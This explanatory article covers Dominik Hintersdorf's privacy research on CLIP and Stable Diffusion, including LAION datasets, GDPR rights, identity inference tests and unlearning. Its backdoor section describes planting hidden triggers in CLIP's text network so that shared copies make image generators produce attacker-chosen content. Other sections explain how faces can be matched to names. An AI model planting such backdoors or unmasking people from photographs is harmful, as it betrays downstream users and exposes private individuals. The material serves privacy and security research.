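# What Dominik Hintersdorf's research implies for privacy law and web-scale training datasets

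## The researcher, the LAION datasets and the legal terms

Dominik Hintersdorf is a computer scientist in Darmstadt, Germany, who studies the privacy and security of machine-learning models, mainly models that handle pictures and text together. Developers train such models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures from the web, usually without asking the people who appear in them. Hintersdorf and his co-authors test what an outsider can learn about those people from the trained model, and whether a developer can remove that information. Their work is relevant to the datasets of LAION, a German non-profit that publishes free lists of web pictures for training, and to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

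Hintersdorf earned his first two degrees at TU Darmstadt, began a doctorate in its Machine Learning Lab in 2021 and joined the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in 2024, according to TU Darmstadt's staff page *Dominik Hintersdorf*. He defended his thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Privacy Risks in Vision and Multi-Modal Models*, in July 2025, according to his own website, *Dominik Hintersdorf*. He is now a senior researcher at DFKI and still has a post at the university. Lukas Struppek, a colleague at both institutions, co-wrote nearly everything on Hintersdorf's *publications* page, often as joint lead author. Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Darmstadt lab, is also a regular co-author. Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic worked with him on the memorization research.

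His papers cover identity inference, memorization and backdoors. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) describes identity inference, which tests whether a model's training data included named pictures of a given person. The memorization work aims to find the parts of an image generator that store particular training pictures. The backdoor work plants hidden behaviour in a model, sometimes to show the danger and sometimes to protect privacy. *Defending Our Privacy with Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses backdoors to make a model treat someone's name as if it read "a person".

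A good part of this research began in KISTRA, a consortium that studied how AI could help police and intelligence services detect crimes early. Germany's federal research ministry funded it from July 2020 to the end of 2023. In *Abschlussbericht*, the final report on Darmstadt's part of the project, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2024) explain that police models may need sensitive training data, so researchers had to check how much of it an attacker could recover. The identity test and the method for removing names both came out of the project.

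### How CLIP matches pictures to texts

Much of Hintersdorf's work concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so a program can treat them as vectors and measure how closely their directions match. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

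In training, the two networks receive a batch of pictures with their captions. The training procedure adjusts the weights, the model's learned numbers, so that each picture's embedding moves towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The captions from the web pages serve as labels, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand. Where a caption is a person's name, the embedding of the face can end up close to the embedding of the name.

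To explain how the trained model works, Hintersdorf and colleagues use a horse and a dog. A user supplies one picture and several texts, say "an image of a horse" and "an image of a dog", and CLIP computes a score for each text:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,z)=\frac{M_{img}(x)\cdot M_{text}(z)}{\lVert M_{img}(x)\rVert\,\lVert M_{text}(z)\rVert}\;e^{\tau}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $z$ is the text, and $M_{img}$ and $M_{text}$ are the two networks. The fraction is the cosine similarity, and $e^{\tau}$ is a scaling factor. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the picture shows a horse, the cosine similarities are 0.28 for the horse text and 0.22 for the dog text, and the scaling factor is 100. The scores are then 28 and 22, and softmax turns this small difference in similarity into a probability of about 99.8 percent for the horse text.

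That figure compares only the texts the user supplies. If the user shows the same horse and supplies only the texts "dog" and "cat", one of the two still scores higher. The user can write any texts, including a list of people's names, as identity inference does.

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million image-text pairs. It searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and included up to 20,000 pairs per query, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI released the model but not the data, so outsiders could not look up whose pictures it was trained on.

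### What a LAION dataset holds

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) set out to give everyone a dataset of that size. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) released about 400 million pairs in *LAION-400M*. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) released 5.85 billion in *LAION-5B*, of which 2.32 billion have English captions.

Each entry in LAION-5B is a row in a table. It contains a picture's web address, caption, height and width, the cosine similarity between picture and caption, and automatic scores for watermarks and sexual content, but not the picture itself. Most captions are dull, such as product names, places or strings of search keywords, but some are about people. One of the twelve randomly drawn captions that Schuhmann and colleagues print is a celebrity headline that names a singer and her former boyfriend.

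The raw material came from Common Crawl, an organization that has archived web pages since 2008. For LAION-5B the builders went through these steps:

1. They searched the archived pages for images with alt-text, the description that a website supplies for users who cannot see the picture. The alt-text became the caption.
2. They downloaded the pictures, with some 300 small cloud machines working in parallel.
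3. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, along with duplicates and files that looked malicious.
4. They ran OpenAI's CLIP on the remaining English pairs and kept those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.28. For all other pairs they used a multilingual version of CLIP that other researchers had built, with a threshold of 0.26.

The last step removed around 90 percent of roughly 50 billion images. For LAION-400M, the builders had chosen a threshold of 0.3 by looking at examples.

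LAION therefore used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is undisclosed, to choose the English pairs for its open dataset. This may have affected which faces were included. OpenAI's researchers had already noted that CLIP could classify pictures of celebrities, so a filter built on it would probably be more likely to keep a correctly named photograph of a film star than one of a stranger.

LAION (2023) describes its datasets as offering "only links to content on the public web, with no images". That is accurate for image files, but the LAION-400M release also included CLIP embeddings, which are derived from the images but are not images themselves. For LAION-5B, the builders computed nine terabytes of embeddings with a larger CLIP model and made those public too.

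Anyone who wants to train on the list has to download the pictures from the original websites. LAION supplies a program for this, and Schuhmann and colleagues estimate that downloading all of LAION-5B takes about a week on ten machines. Schuhmann and colleagues advise people who find a picture of themselves to ask the hosting website to delete it. The picture then disappears from the dataset "automatically", because the dataset holds only its address. LAION also has a form for requesting removal of the link. Neither route affects copies that developers have already downloaded or models they have already trained.

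In the LAION-5B paper, the dataset's builders acknowledge that others might identify people in the data by face recognition or from the captions, that some of the content is sensitive, and that they notified nobody. They argue that website owners consent to crawling when their sites' crawler instructions allow it, but concede that the people in a photograph may never have agreed to its upload. They recommend the dataset for academic research only.

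### From the list to CLIP and Stable Diffusion

To check that the data were good enough, LAION's researchers used them to train new CLIP models with OpenCLIP, an open-source program for training such models. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the smallest of these models, trained on LAION-400M, scored 62.9 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for OpenAI's model of the same design. The largest scored 72.8 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for OpenAI's. "CLIP" therefore refers to a family of models with different training data. The LAION versions have a large advantage for privacy researchers because anyone can search the captions for a name to check whether a test correctly determined that it was in the data.

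Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. Its developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, first on the English image-text pairs at low resolution (237,000 training steps), then on a high-resolution subset (194,000), and finally on pictures with high automatic scores for attractiveness (905,000). It also uses a CLIP text network to turn the user's request into numbers that steer the picture. What CLIP has learned about a name could therefore affect what Stable Diffusion draws.

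### Ties between Hintersdorf's group and LAION

The one clear personal tie between Hintersdorf and LAION is Patrick Schramowski, a research group leader at DFKI. Schramowski is an author of the LAION-5B paper, which lists his affiliations as LAION, TU Darmstadt and the Hessian Center for AI. He helped with tagging sexual and otherwise inappropriate content and wrote the passages on ethics. He is also an author of *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, which does not list LAION among his affiliations.

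Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting wrote the first version of *CLIPping Privacy* (2022). Schramowski, Manuel Brack and Felix Friedrich joined them for the 2024 journal version. The identity inference attack was already in the 2022 title, so the attack predates the link with a LAION author.

Schramowski's current ties to LAION are less clear. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists LAION among his organizations, along with LeoLM, LAION's project for German language models. His TU Darmstadt page mentions no LAION role, and LAION's team page, *The network*, did not include him in November 2026.

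Hintersdorf, Brack and Kersting are not on that team page either, and Hintersdorf's career timeline has no entry for LAION. The team page also omits Schramowski, who worked on a LAION dataset, so it is weak evidence of who was involved in earlier years. Still, nothing in these records shows that Hintersdorf has been a LAION member.

Other connections are looser. LAION tagged inappropriate images with Q16, a tool that Schramowski and Kersting had built with Christopher Tauchmann. "The Third Wave of AI", a cluster project of the state of Hesse, supported both Schramowski's part in LAION-5B and the identity inference paper. The Darmstadt researchers also continued to write together. The *Patrick Schramowski* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2025 article on fairness in image generators by Hintersdorf, Schramowski, Brack, Kersting and others.

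Everything else is use of public material, available to any researcher without asking LAION. Hintersdorf and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions for celebrities' names, took pictures from LAION-5B for a controlled experiment, and attacked CLIP models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on LAION-400M. They also used a search tool by Romain Beaumont, one of LAION's founders.

The LAION-400M paper is older than the identity inference work, and the LAION-5B paper cites nothing by Hintersdorf. That omission means little, because *CLIPping Privacy* appeared in September 2022, only weeks before the LAION-5B paper. The LAION-5B paper discusses privacy in terms of links to personal pictures and anonymizing faces before training, while Hintersdorf's group studied what a trained model might reveal about the people in its data.

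### The GDPR's terms

Article 4 of the GDPR defines *personal data* as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". A natural person is a human being, not a company. Someone is identifiable if others can single them out directly or indirectly, for instance by name, an identification number, location data or features of their physical or social identity. A customer number is personal data if somebody can trace it to the customer. *Processing* covers nearly anything one can do with such data, including collecting, storing, passing on and deleting it. The *controller* is the person or organization that decides why and how to process the data.

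*Biometric data* is a narrower class of personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. The article gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples, but a recital (an explanatory passage at the head of the law) adds that photographs fall under the definition only when processed by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Article 9 forbids processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

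A *legal basis* is the ground that makes processing lawful. Article 6 lists six: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Legitimate interests do not suffice where the person's own interests or fundamental rights override them, particularly when that person is a child.

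The *right of access*, in Article 15, lets a person ask a controller whether it processes data about them. If it does, the person can get a copy of the data and information such as the purpose of the processing, the recipients and, if the data came from elsewhere, any available information about its source. The controller normally has one month to respond.

Article 17 gives people the *right to erasure*, also known as the right to be forgotten. A person can require a controller to delete data about them without undue delay, but only on certain grounds, for example if the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose, the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis exists, the person has successfully objected to the processing, or the processing was unlawful. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of the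 request. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, for legal claims, and for scientific research that erasure would probably make impossible or seriously impair.

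## Testing whether a model was trained on a person's pictures

Before people can use the GDPR's rights of access and erasure against a model developer, they need some reason to think that the developer has their pictures. They can search the captions in a LAION dataset, but OpenAI keeps CLIP's training data secret, so there they can only query the model. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular file was in a model's training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues designed the identity inference attack (IDIA) to test whether any pictures of a particular person were in it. The tester can use any photographs of that person and does not need the exact ones the developer scraped. Security researchers usually call such a test an "attack", even when people use it to check for their own pictures.

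### How the identity inference attack works

The tester needs the person's name, some photographs and a CLIP model that returns matching scores. Access to the model's weights is unnecessary. The test then runs as follows:

1. Collect up to 30 photographs of the person.
2. Make a list of 1,000 names, including the real one. Hintersdorf and colleagues built the others by combining common American first names and surnames at random.
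3. Put every name into 21 sentence templates, such as "a photo of X", "actor X" and "X at a gala".
4. Take one template and one photograph, compute the CLIP score for all 1,000 sentences, and note the name with the highest score. Do this for every photograph.
5. Record the name that came top for the most photographs as that template's answer.
6. Repeat for the other templates and count how many answers are the real name.

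If $z_n^*$ is the answer from template $n$, the count is

$$S=\sum_{n=1}^{21}\mathbf{1}\left[z_n^*=z_{real}\right]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verdict is positive if $S$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Hintersdorf and colleagues set $\tau=1$, so one correct template out of 21 is enough.

Suppose an invented actor, Marta Lindqvist, has 30 photographs. With the template "a photo of X", her name scores highest for 11 photographs, "Laura Peterson" for 8, and other names for the remaining 11. Her name scores highest most often, so this template is a hit. With "X at a gala", "Laura Peterson" scores highest for 13 photographs and Marta's name for 9, so this template is a miss. If four of the 21 templates return Marta's name, $S=4$ and the test's conclusion is that named pictures of her were in the training data. The whole procedure takes 630,000 scores.

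Hintersdorf and colleagues put the chance of this happening by luck at $(1/1000)^k$, where $k$ is the number of photographs that received the right name. That treats the photographs as independent draws, which seems too generous. Thirty pictures of one face look alike, and a model that has never seen the person may give most of them the same name. In the extreme case, where it gives them all the same name, each template is a single draw from 1,000 names, and 21 independent draws would produce a false hit about 2 percent of the time, which is still low but far more than one in a million.

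### Results for LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions

To check the test's answers, Hintersdorf and colleagues had to know who was in the data. They searched all 400 million captions in LAION-400M for the names of 507 actors from FaceScrub, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and found every name.

That left nobody to test for false alarms. The researchers therefore added 18 European actors they didn't expect to find on English-language websites, and found ten of them too. The search wrongly counts namesakes as matches and misses uncaptioned faces. Hintersdorf and colleagues assumed that celebrities' names are distinctive enough for this not to matter much.

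The final group had 144 people who each appeared fewer than 300 times in the data, and the 8 absent Europeans. With 30 photographs per person, the test flagged more than 69 percent of the people in the data (the true-positive rate) on each of three CLIP models. It flagged none of the absent people, a false-positive rate of zero. The true-positive rate rose with model size. On the largest model, the test flagged about three in five of the people who had only 25 to 50 captioned pictures among the 400 million.

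For a more controlled experiment, the researchers used Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 2.8 million image-text pairs whose makers had replaced names in the captions with general words such as "actor". They chose 200 FaceScrub actors who rarely appeared in it and added pictures of 100 of them from LAION-5B, captioned with their names. They added no pictures of the other 100. They then trained 18 CLIP models, one for each combination of three model designs and six quantities of pictures per added person.

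| Named pictures per person | People in the data whom the test flagged |
|---|---|
| 75 | above 95 percent |
| 10 | about two in three |
| 1 | 24.9 percent (ViT-B/32 design) |

With 75 pictures of each person, the false-positive rate stayed below 1.8 percent. A single named picture among 2.8 million can be enough for the test to detect that a model was trained on someone's pictures. But the test misses three out of four people with only one picture in the training data, so a negative result means very little for someone with one or two captioned pictures online. The Conceptual Captions models went through a far smaller dataset than LAION 50 times, so models trained on a full LAION dataset may well reveal less per picture.

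Hintersdorf and colleagues tested only public figures, partly because they needed many photographs of each person and partly to avoid intruding on private individuals. A film star can more or less assume that a model was trained on their pictures. The test would be more useful to an unknown person with a few captioned pictures, but the researchers didn't measure how well it works for such people.

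### How often the test is wrong

Hintersdorf and colleagues propose that people use the test to check companies' statements about their training data, and write that its reliability could make it "especially interesting to use as evidence in court cases". Under their proposal, someone with a positive result could demand that the company delete their data and leave it out of future training. This depends on the false-positive rate being as low as it looks.

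Hintersdorf had earlier been rather sceptical of this kind of evidence. In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) tried three membership tests that rely on how confident an image classifier is. The tests gave false positives for roughly 39 to 60 percent of unseen pictures of the same kind as the training data. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and these assigned near-certain scores to many unfamiliar pictures, sometimes even to random noise. The researchers could also produce unlimited false positives with an image generator. They wrote that court evidence would need high accuracy across different kinds of data and models.

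Identity inference avoids this fault. An overconfident model that predicts a wrong name produces no hit, because the right name has to be chosen over 999 others.

The LAION-400M result is still thin, because it rests on eight absent people. If the true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors among eight people is $(1-p)^8$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent bound:

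$$p = 1-0.05^{1/8}\approx 0.31$$

Even with zero errors, the test could therefore still wrongly flag up to about 31 percent of absent people. Hintersdorf and colleagues repeated the attack 20 times with different photographs, but of the same eight people, so the repeats do not lower that limit. The Conceptual Captions experiment is better evidence of a low error rate because it included 100 absent people, but its models had a much smaller training set.

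Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, reran the attack on a larger and more varied group, with about 7,000 people whose names appeared in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, and about 1,000 whom they counted as absent. They also varied the threshold instead of accepting any single hit. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the absent group, the test caught 45 to 55 percent of the people in the data, depending on the model. At one that wrongly flagged 0.25 percent, or two or three people, it caught 14 to 21 percent. They counted someone as present only if they found more than ten caption matches, so a few of the "absent" people may have been in the data, which would make the test look worse than it is.

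Webster and Furon suspect that some false positives come from race and gender. If a photograph shows a woman of Korean descent and hers is the only Korean name among 1,000 mostly Anglo-American ones, a model could pick it without having been trained on her pictures. The original experiments had little chance of exposing this because the FaceScrub dataset has only 46 non-white people. Webster and Furon replaced the short name list with about a million names from Wikipedia. With only ten photographs per person and a single prompt template, the test then detected 25 to 36 percent of the people in the training data at the stricter setting. Any serious use of the test should include a longer and more varied list of names, which is an easy improvement to make.

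A company in court would probably look for such weak spots. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor presents files that a test has flagged, and the developer responds with similar files that everyone agrees were never in the data. In one experiment, the false-positive rate on these lookalikes was over 1,800 times the 0.003 percent the auditor could have claimed. To challenge identity inference, the developer might present siblings who share a surname, or strangers with similar faces and names. Rezaei and Liu also suggest that tests may work better for a person than for an individual file, because current methods detect groups of similar pictures and one person's pictures form such a group.

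### Why more test cases may not settle it

Testing more absent people would tighten the 31 percent bound. But Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no number of such cases can establish the error rate a court needs. That rate is how often the test would wrongly indicate that the claimant's data was used if the developer had trained this model without it. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without that data. Outsiders don't know a commercial model's full training set or exact training procedure, and retraining would be prohibitively expensive anyway.

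Trying the test on other absent people measures how one finished model treats different people, not how often the test would wrongly flag the person in dispute. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose the test wrongly flags a certain item half the time when a model was trained without it, but never flags any other absent item. Checks on the other items would give a false-positive rate of zero, while the true rate for the item in dispute is 50 percent.

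They prove that a different kind of test does have a known limit. A data owner draws an item $x$ at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ and publishes it. Later the owner ranks everything in $\mathcal{X}$ by how familiar the model is with it, and makes an accusation only if $x$ is among the top $k$. Then

$$\text{false-positive rate}\le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

The proof uses the fact that at most $k$ items can occupy the top $k$ places, whatever the model. If the model did not depend on which item the owner drew, the chance that the drawn item is in the top $k$ is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. With 1,000 possible items and $k=1$, the limit is 0.1 percent.

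The limit does not apply to identity inference, even though the real name must also come first among 1,000, because nobody drew the person's name at random from that list. Parents chose the name, and the tester built the list around it. Names and faces both correlate with sex, origin and generation, so the 1,000 names are also not equally likely to begin with.

The model must also be independent of the random draw, and publishing the work can break that independence. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random over "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and reviews, but on none of the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability. This objection has less force against identity inference, which tests whether *any* named pictures of a person were in the data, so a captioned fan photograph counts as a correct hit. That breadth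 makes a positive result less useful in court, because it cannot show which picture the developer used or whether the developer had permission.

The best defence of the test is that a model is unlikely to link a person's name to their face correctly if it has never had data on them. Webster and Furon make a similar argument. Faces carry little information about names, so a model should give a person it wasn't trained on a more or less random name, apart from cultural similarity. They argue that this gives a tester "some level of confidence" even without knowing the training data. The argument rests on plausibility and doesn't provide the error rate that Zhang and colleagues ask for. Its strength would depend on the case. An unusual name that wins on most templates against a million varied alternatives is hard to attribute to luck, and is much stronger evidence than a common name that wins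 on one template out of 21.

Zhang and colleagues accept three other ways to prove that a developer used someone's data:

- *Canaries* are random strings that a publisher hides in a web page, for example in its code. The ranking limit applies to them because the publisher really does draw them at random and hardly anyone except a crawler reads them.
- *Watermarks* are subtle statistical patterns. A random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher's text favours green ones. In one example, a model's output had 28 green words where ordinary writing would have about 9, which would happen by chance with a probability of $7\times10^{-14}$.
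- *Extraction* means getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive piece of the data, which is very unlikely if the model never had it.

Canaries, watermarks and extraction are not much help to someone whose photograph is already in LAION-5B. Canaries and watermarks have to be added before the photograph is crawled. Extraction might work on an image generator that reproduces the photograph, but CLIP only returns scores and embeddings. For future uploads, a person could add a random code to a portrait's alt-text and later test how the model ranks that code against other random codes, but LAION's similarity filter might discard a pair with such an odd caption.

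### Whether CLIP tests detect membership or a difference between datasets

Gomez (2026) also points out, in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, that researchers often take their training examples from one dataset and their outside examples from another, so a test can succeed just by telling the datasets apart. In Gomez's experiment, a classifier that read only the captions and never queried CLIP separated LAION-400M from three other datasets with a score of 98 percent. The score is the chance that a random training example ranks above a random outside one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

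Gomez then trained a CLIP model on 400 million pairs and held back others from the same shuffled source. On 27,000 pairs of each kind, the published attacks scored between 50 and 51 percent. A new attack that used the model's gradients, and so needed its weights, scored only 53.5 percent. The size of the training set explains much of why these scores are so low. Gomez derives that the average gap in similarity between training pairs and fresh pairs shrinks in proportion to $T/N$, where $T$ is the number of passes through the data and $N$ is the number of pairs. As the training set grew from 4 million to 40 million to 400 million pairs, the score of a simple similarity test fell from 94 to 62.5 to 51 percent.

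Gomez counts Hintersdorf's attack among the methods with misleadingly strong results, but did not run it on the benchmark. Gomez also exempts the attack in the paper's limitations, because the derivation covers overall similarity between a picture and its caption and does not rule out a model remembering a particular face or rare word. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence against tests for single image-text pairs, but only indirect evidence about identity inference.

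The underlying worry applies to the LAION-400M experiment, where the absent people were all lesser-known Europeans and most of the others came from a collection of largely American celebrities. It applies much less to the Conceptual Captions experiment, where both groups of 100 came from FaceScrub, but that experiment used a small dataset, which Gomez also warns about. The experiment most likely to settle the disagreement would test matched groups of people on a web-scale model whose training data the researchers control, and nobody has yet done this.

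### Testing with only a name, or only a face

Identity inference requires the tester to send photographs of a person to a company that may not already have any. *TUNI* (Li, Cheng and Jia, 2024) is meant to avoid this by sending only the name. It starts from random noise and adjusts it until CLIP scores it as a good match for the name. It repeats this 100 times and records how good the matches are and how much the resulting images differ. It does the same for 50 strings of gibberish, which were almost certainly not in the training data. The model is judged to have been trained on the person's pictures if at least three of four anomaly detectors flag the name's results as different from those for the gibberish.

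On Hintersdorf's Conceptual Captions models, TUNI was right 90 to 95 percent of the time for two designs and 68 to 69 percent for the third. Li and colleagues report that it beat identity inference, but they gave identity inference 3 photographs per person instead of 30. Oddly, in their tests identity inference found about 40 percent of the people in the data whether the model had trained on 1 picture of each or 75, while Hintersdorf and colleagues saw a steep rise as the number of pictures increased. Even on the two designs where TUNI did best, about one in seven of its positive results was wrong, so it might do for a first check but not for an accusation.

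*Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) extends name-only tests to CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, but the tester needs access to the model's gradients, which an ordinary user of a company's service would not have. *NAMESAKES* (2026) describes a probe for image generators that needs neither photographs nor access to the model's internals. It checks for signs that the generator has learned a coherent identity for a name.

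Webster and Furon started from the face alone and used CLIP to match it to one of more than a million names. On the most vulnerable model, they recovered the names of about a third of the people in their collection, and fewer than 0.5 percent of the answers were wrong. So the property that lets people check whether a developer used their pictures also lets a stranger identify someone from a photograph, at least if that person is famous enough to have a Wikipedia page.

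Webster and Furon also extracted names from models trained on DataComp, a web dataset whose makers had blurred faces to protect privacy. They recovered about 36 percent of the people's names from one of these models at 95 percent precision. The figure fell to 2 percent when they cropped the test photographs tightly to the face, so the model seems to have relied heavily on hair, clothing or surroundings. They conclude that the blurring was probably too weak.

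## Removing people and images from a model, and hiding behaviour in one

A developer who has trained a model on someone's pictures can delete the pictures and retrain the model, but retraining a model like Stable Diffusion is expensive. Altering the finished weights, which researchers call *unlearning*, is cheaper. Hintersdorf's group developed its first unlearning method from an attack.

### Backdoors in a shared text network

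A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) planted backdoors in the CLIP text network that Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts. They briefly retrained this network and left the image generator unchanged. With ordinary prompts, the altered system produced almost the same pictures as before. When a prompt contained the trigger, which could be a single unobtrusive character, the system produced what the attacker had chosen or added a feature the user had not asked for. Even with 32 backdoors in the network, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly.

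Many projects download CLIP's text network from a model-sharing site and use it unchanged, so anyone who gets them to download an altered copy controls part of what they build. Struppek and colleagues also put an altered network into a tool that searches LAION-5B, and the triggers made the tool return pictures close to the attacker's descriptions. They tested only CLIP and Stable Diffusion, but expected other text networks to be similarly vulnerable.

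They noticed that the trigger could also be an ordinary word. Retraining can then make the network treat that word as blank, which removes the concept from the user's request. This worked when they tried it on words associated with nudity, though a prompt about taking a shower could still lead to nude pictures. They suggested that people's names could be removed in the same way.

### Making CLIP forget a name or a face

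Hintersdorf, Struppek and two co-authors developed that suggestion into a privacy method. It starts with two copies of CLIP's text network. One, $M$, stays frozen, and training changes the other, $\tilde{M}$, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}d\big(M(x),\tilde{M}(x)\big)-\alpha\,\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{x\in Z}d\big(\Delta,\tilde{M}(x)\big)+\beta\,\lVert\tilde{\theta}-\theta\rVert$$

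Here $d$ is cosine similarity, and the minus signs make training increase both similarities. The sum over $T$, a set of ordinary captions, keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, so the model stays useful. The sum over $Z$, a set of captions containing the person's name, plants the backdoor by pulling each embedding towards $\Delta$, the embedding of the same caption with "human" in place of the name. The number $\alpha$ balances the two sums, and the last term keeps the new weights $\tilde{\theta}$ near the original weights $\theta$.

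Hintersdorf and colleagues made the captions in $Z$ by replacing a random word with the name, so that "A boat on a lake" became "A boat Joe Biden a lake". For faces, they retrained the image network instead, pasting the person's face into unrelated photographs and using the average embedding of all the FaceScrub celebrities as the target.

They measured success with the identity inference attack, choosing only people whom it had correctly flagged before. These are the results for 64 people at once:

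| | Before | After removing 64 names | After removing 64 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whom identity inference flags | 100% | 0% | about 12% |
| Change in ImageNet accuracy | – | −0.05 points | −4.73 points |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with small pictures of objects | 68.7% | 68.7% | 44.0% |
| Accuracy at naming FaceScrub celebrities | 54.0% | 52.7% | 0.2% |

The two ImageNet figures are for training with the last term of the loss. Without it, the losses were 0.68 points for names and 5.92 for faces. (The paper's running text attributes the 0.05-point loss to the models trained without the term, but the tables in its appendix show the opposite.)

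Removing names works very well by this measure, and each extra name adds only about 0.07 seconds of training. The group also tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three famous men, one at a time. The generated portraits no longer looked like them, but poses and backgrounds mostly stayed the same.

Removing faces was imprecise. After the removal of 64 faces, CLIP could hardly name any of the several hundred FaceScrub celebrities, and Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect that it had unlearned faces in general. Removal worked less well on an older CLIP design, where identity inference still flagged half of the 64 people. Faces are harder to remove than names because a face changes with angle, light and age, while a name is always spelled the same way. Face embeddings also lie closer together, with an average similarity of 0.48 compared with 0.30 for captions containing the names, so it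 is harder to move one without moving its neighbours. Removing both names and faces reduced the detection rate to zero for every group size, but it reduced accuracy about as much as removing faces alone.

The method needs only the person's name or about 30 photographs of their face, not the original training data. Someone who wants their face removed from CLIP may therefore have to give the developer more photographs of it. Hintersdorf and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of removal, and they expect the name-based version to fail on nicknames such as "Terminator", which does not contain the trigger "Arnold Schwarzenegger".

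Removing only the name has another weakness, which the group does not discuss. The image network is unchanged, so anyone who still has the original text network can pair the two and restore the link between name and face. The altered model may also reveal who asked to be removed. The group rejected a simple name filter because the developer would have to publish the list of blocked names with the model. But a removed name now has almost the same embedding as "human", so someone could run a long list of names through the network and pick out those with embeddings close to that word's. *SUGAR* (2025), which describes a way to remove many identities from an image generator, similarly criticizes older methods for turning every removed person into an average face or noise, because this leaves a recognizable pattern that simple tests can find.

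A failed identity inference attack also doesn't prove that the information is gone. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, examined 13 unlearning methods on a model that answers questions about pictures. They made it forget three celebrities and keep seven others, then tried to recover its knowledge of the three with hints in the prompt or further training. They conclude that many methods hide knowledge more than they remove it. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), a little extra training made a face recognition model focus again on the eyes, nose and mouth of a person it had supposedly forgotten. The backdoor method is not among the 13, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of it. The experiment would be fairly easy, and I expect the method would do badly, because it trains the network to redirect a name and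 has no step that erases what the network learned about the person.

### Switching off the neurons that reproduce a picture

Stable Diffusion has memorized some training pictures so closely that their captions make it draw near-exact copies, whatever random noise it starts from. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 LAION captions that other researchers had already linked to memorized pictures. Some of these captions produce exact copies, and others reproduce only a template, such as the same phone case with a different pattern.

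They needed a quick way to measure memorization. With an ordinary prompt, the model's first denoising step depends heavily on the starting noise, but with a memorized prompt it heads towards the same picture every time. NeMo runs this step from several random starts and measures how similar the results are. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, give a mathematical reason why one step can be enough. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference by a guidance factor $g$. If training has fitted a caption and picture $x^*$ closely enough, the prediction with the prompt is already close to $x^*$, while the one without it is close to $\mu$, the average of the training data. The combined prediction is then roughly

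$$\mu+g\,(x^*-\mu)$$

so guidance pushes the generator hard towards the memorized picture from the start. The proof assumes that the model makes the best possible predictions, which real models only approximate.

NeMo searches the layers through which the text enters the image generator:

1. It measures each neuron's usual activation on ordinary prompts, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
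2. It runs the memorized prompt and computes how unusual each neuron's activation $a_i$ is, $z_i=(a_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$. If a neuron usually has an activation of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and now has 0.50, its score is 6.
3. It switches off all neurons with scores beyond 5 in either direction. If the memorization measure is still too high, it lowers the threshold by 0.25 and tries again, also adding the most active neurons in each layer.
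4. It switches the candidates back on, first by layer and then one at a time. Any neuron that makes no difference stays on.

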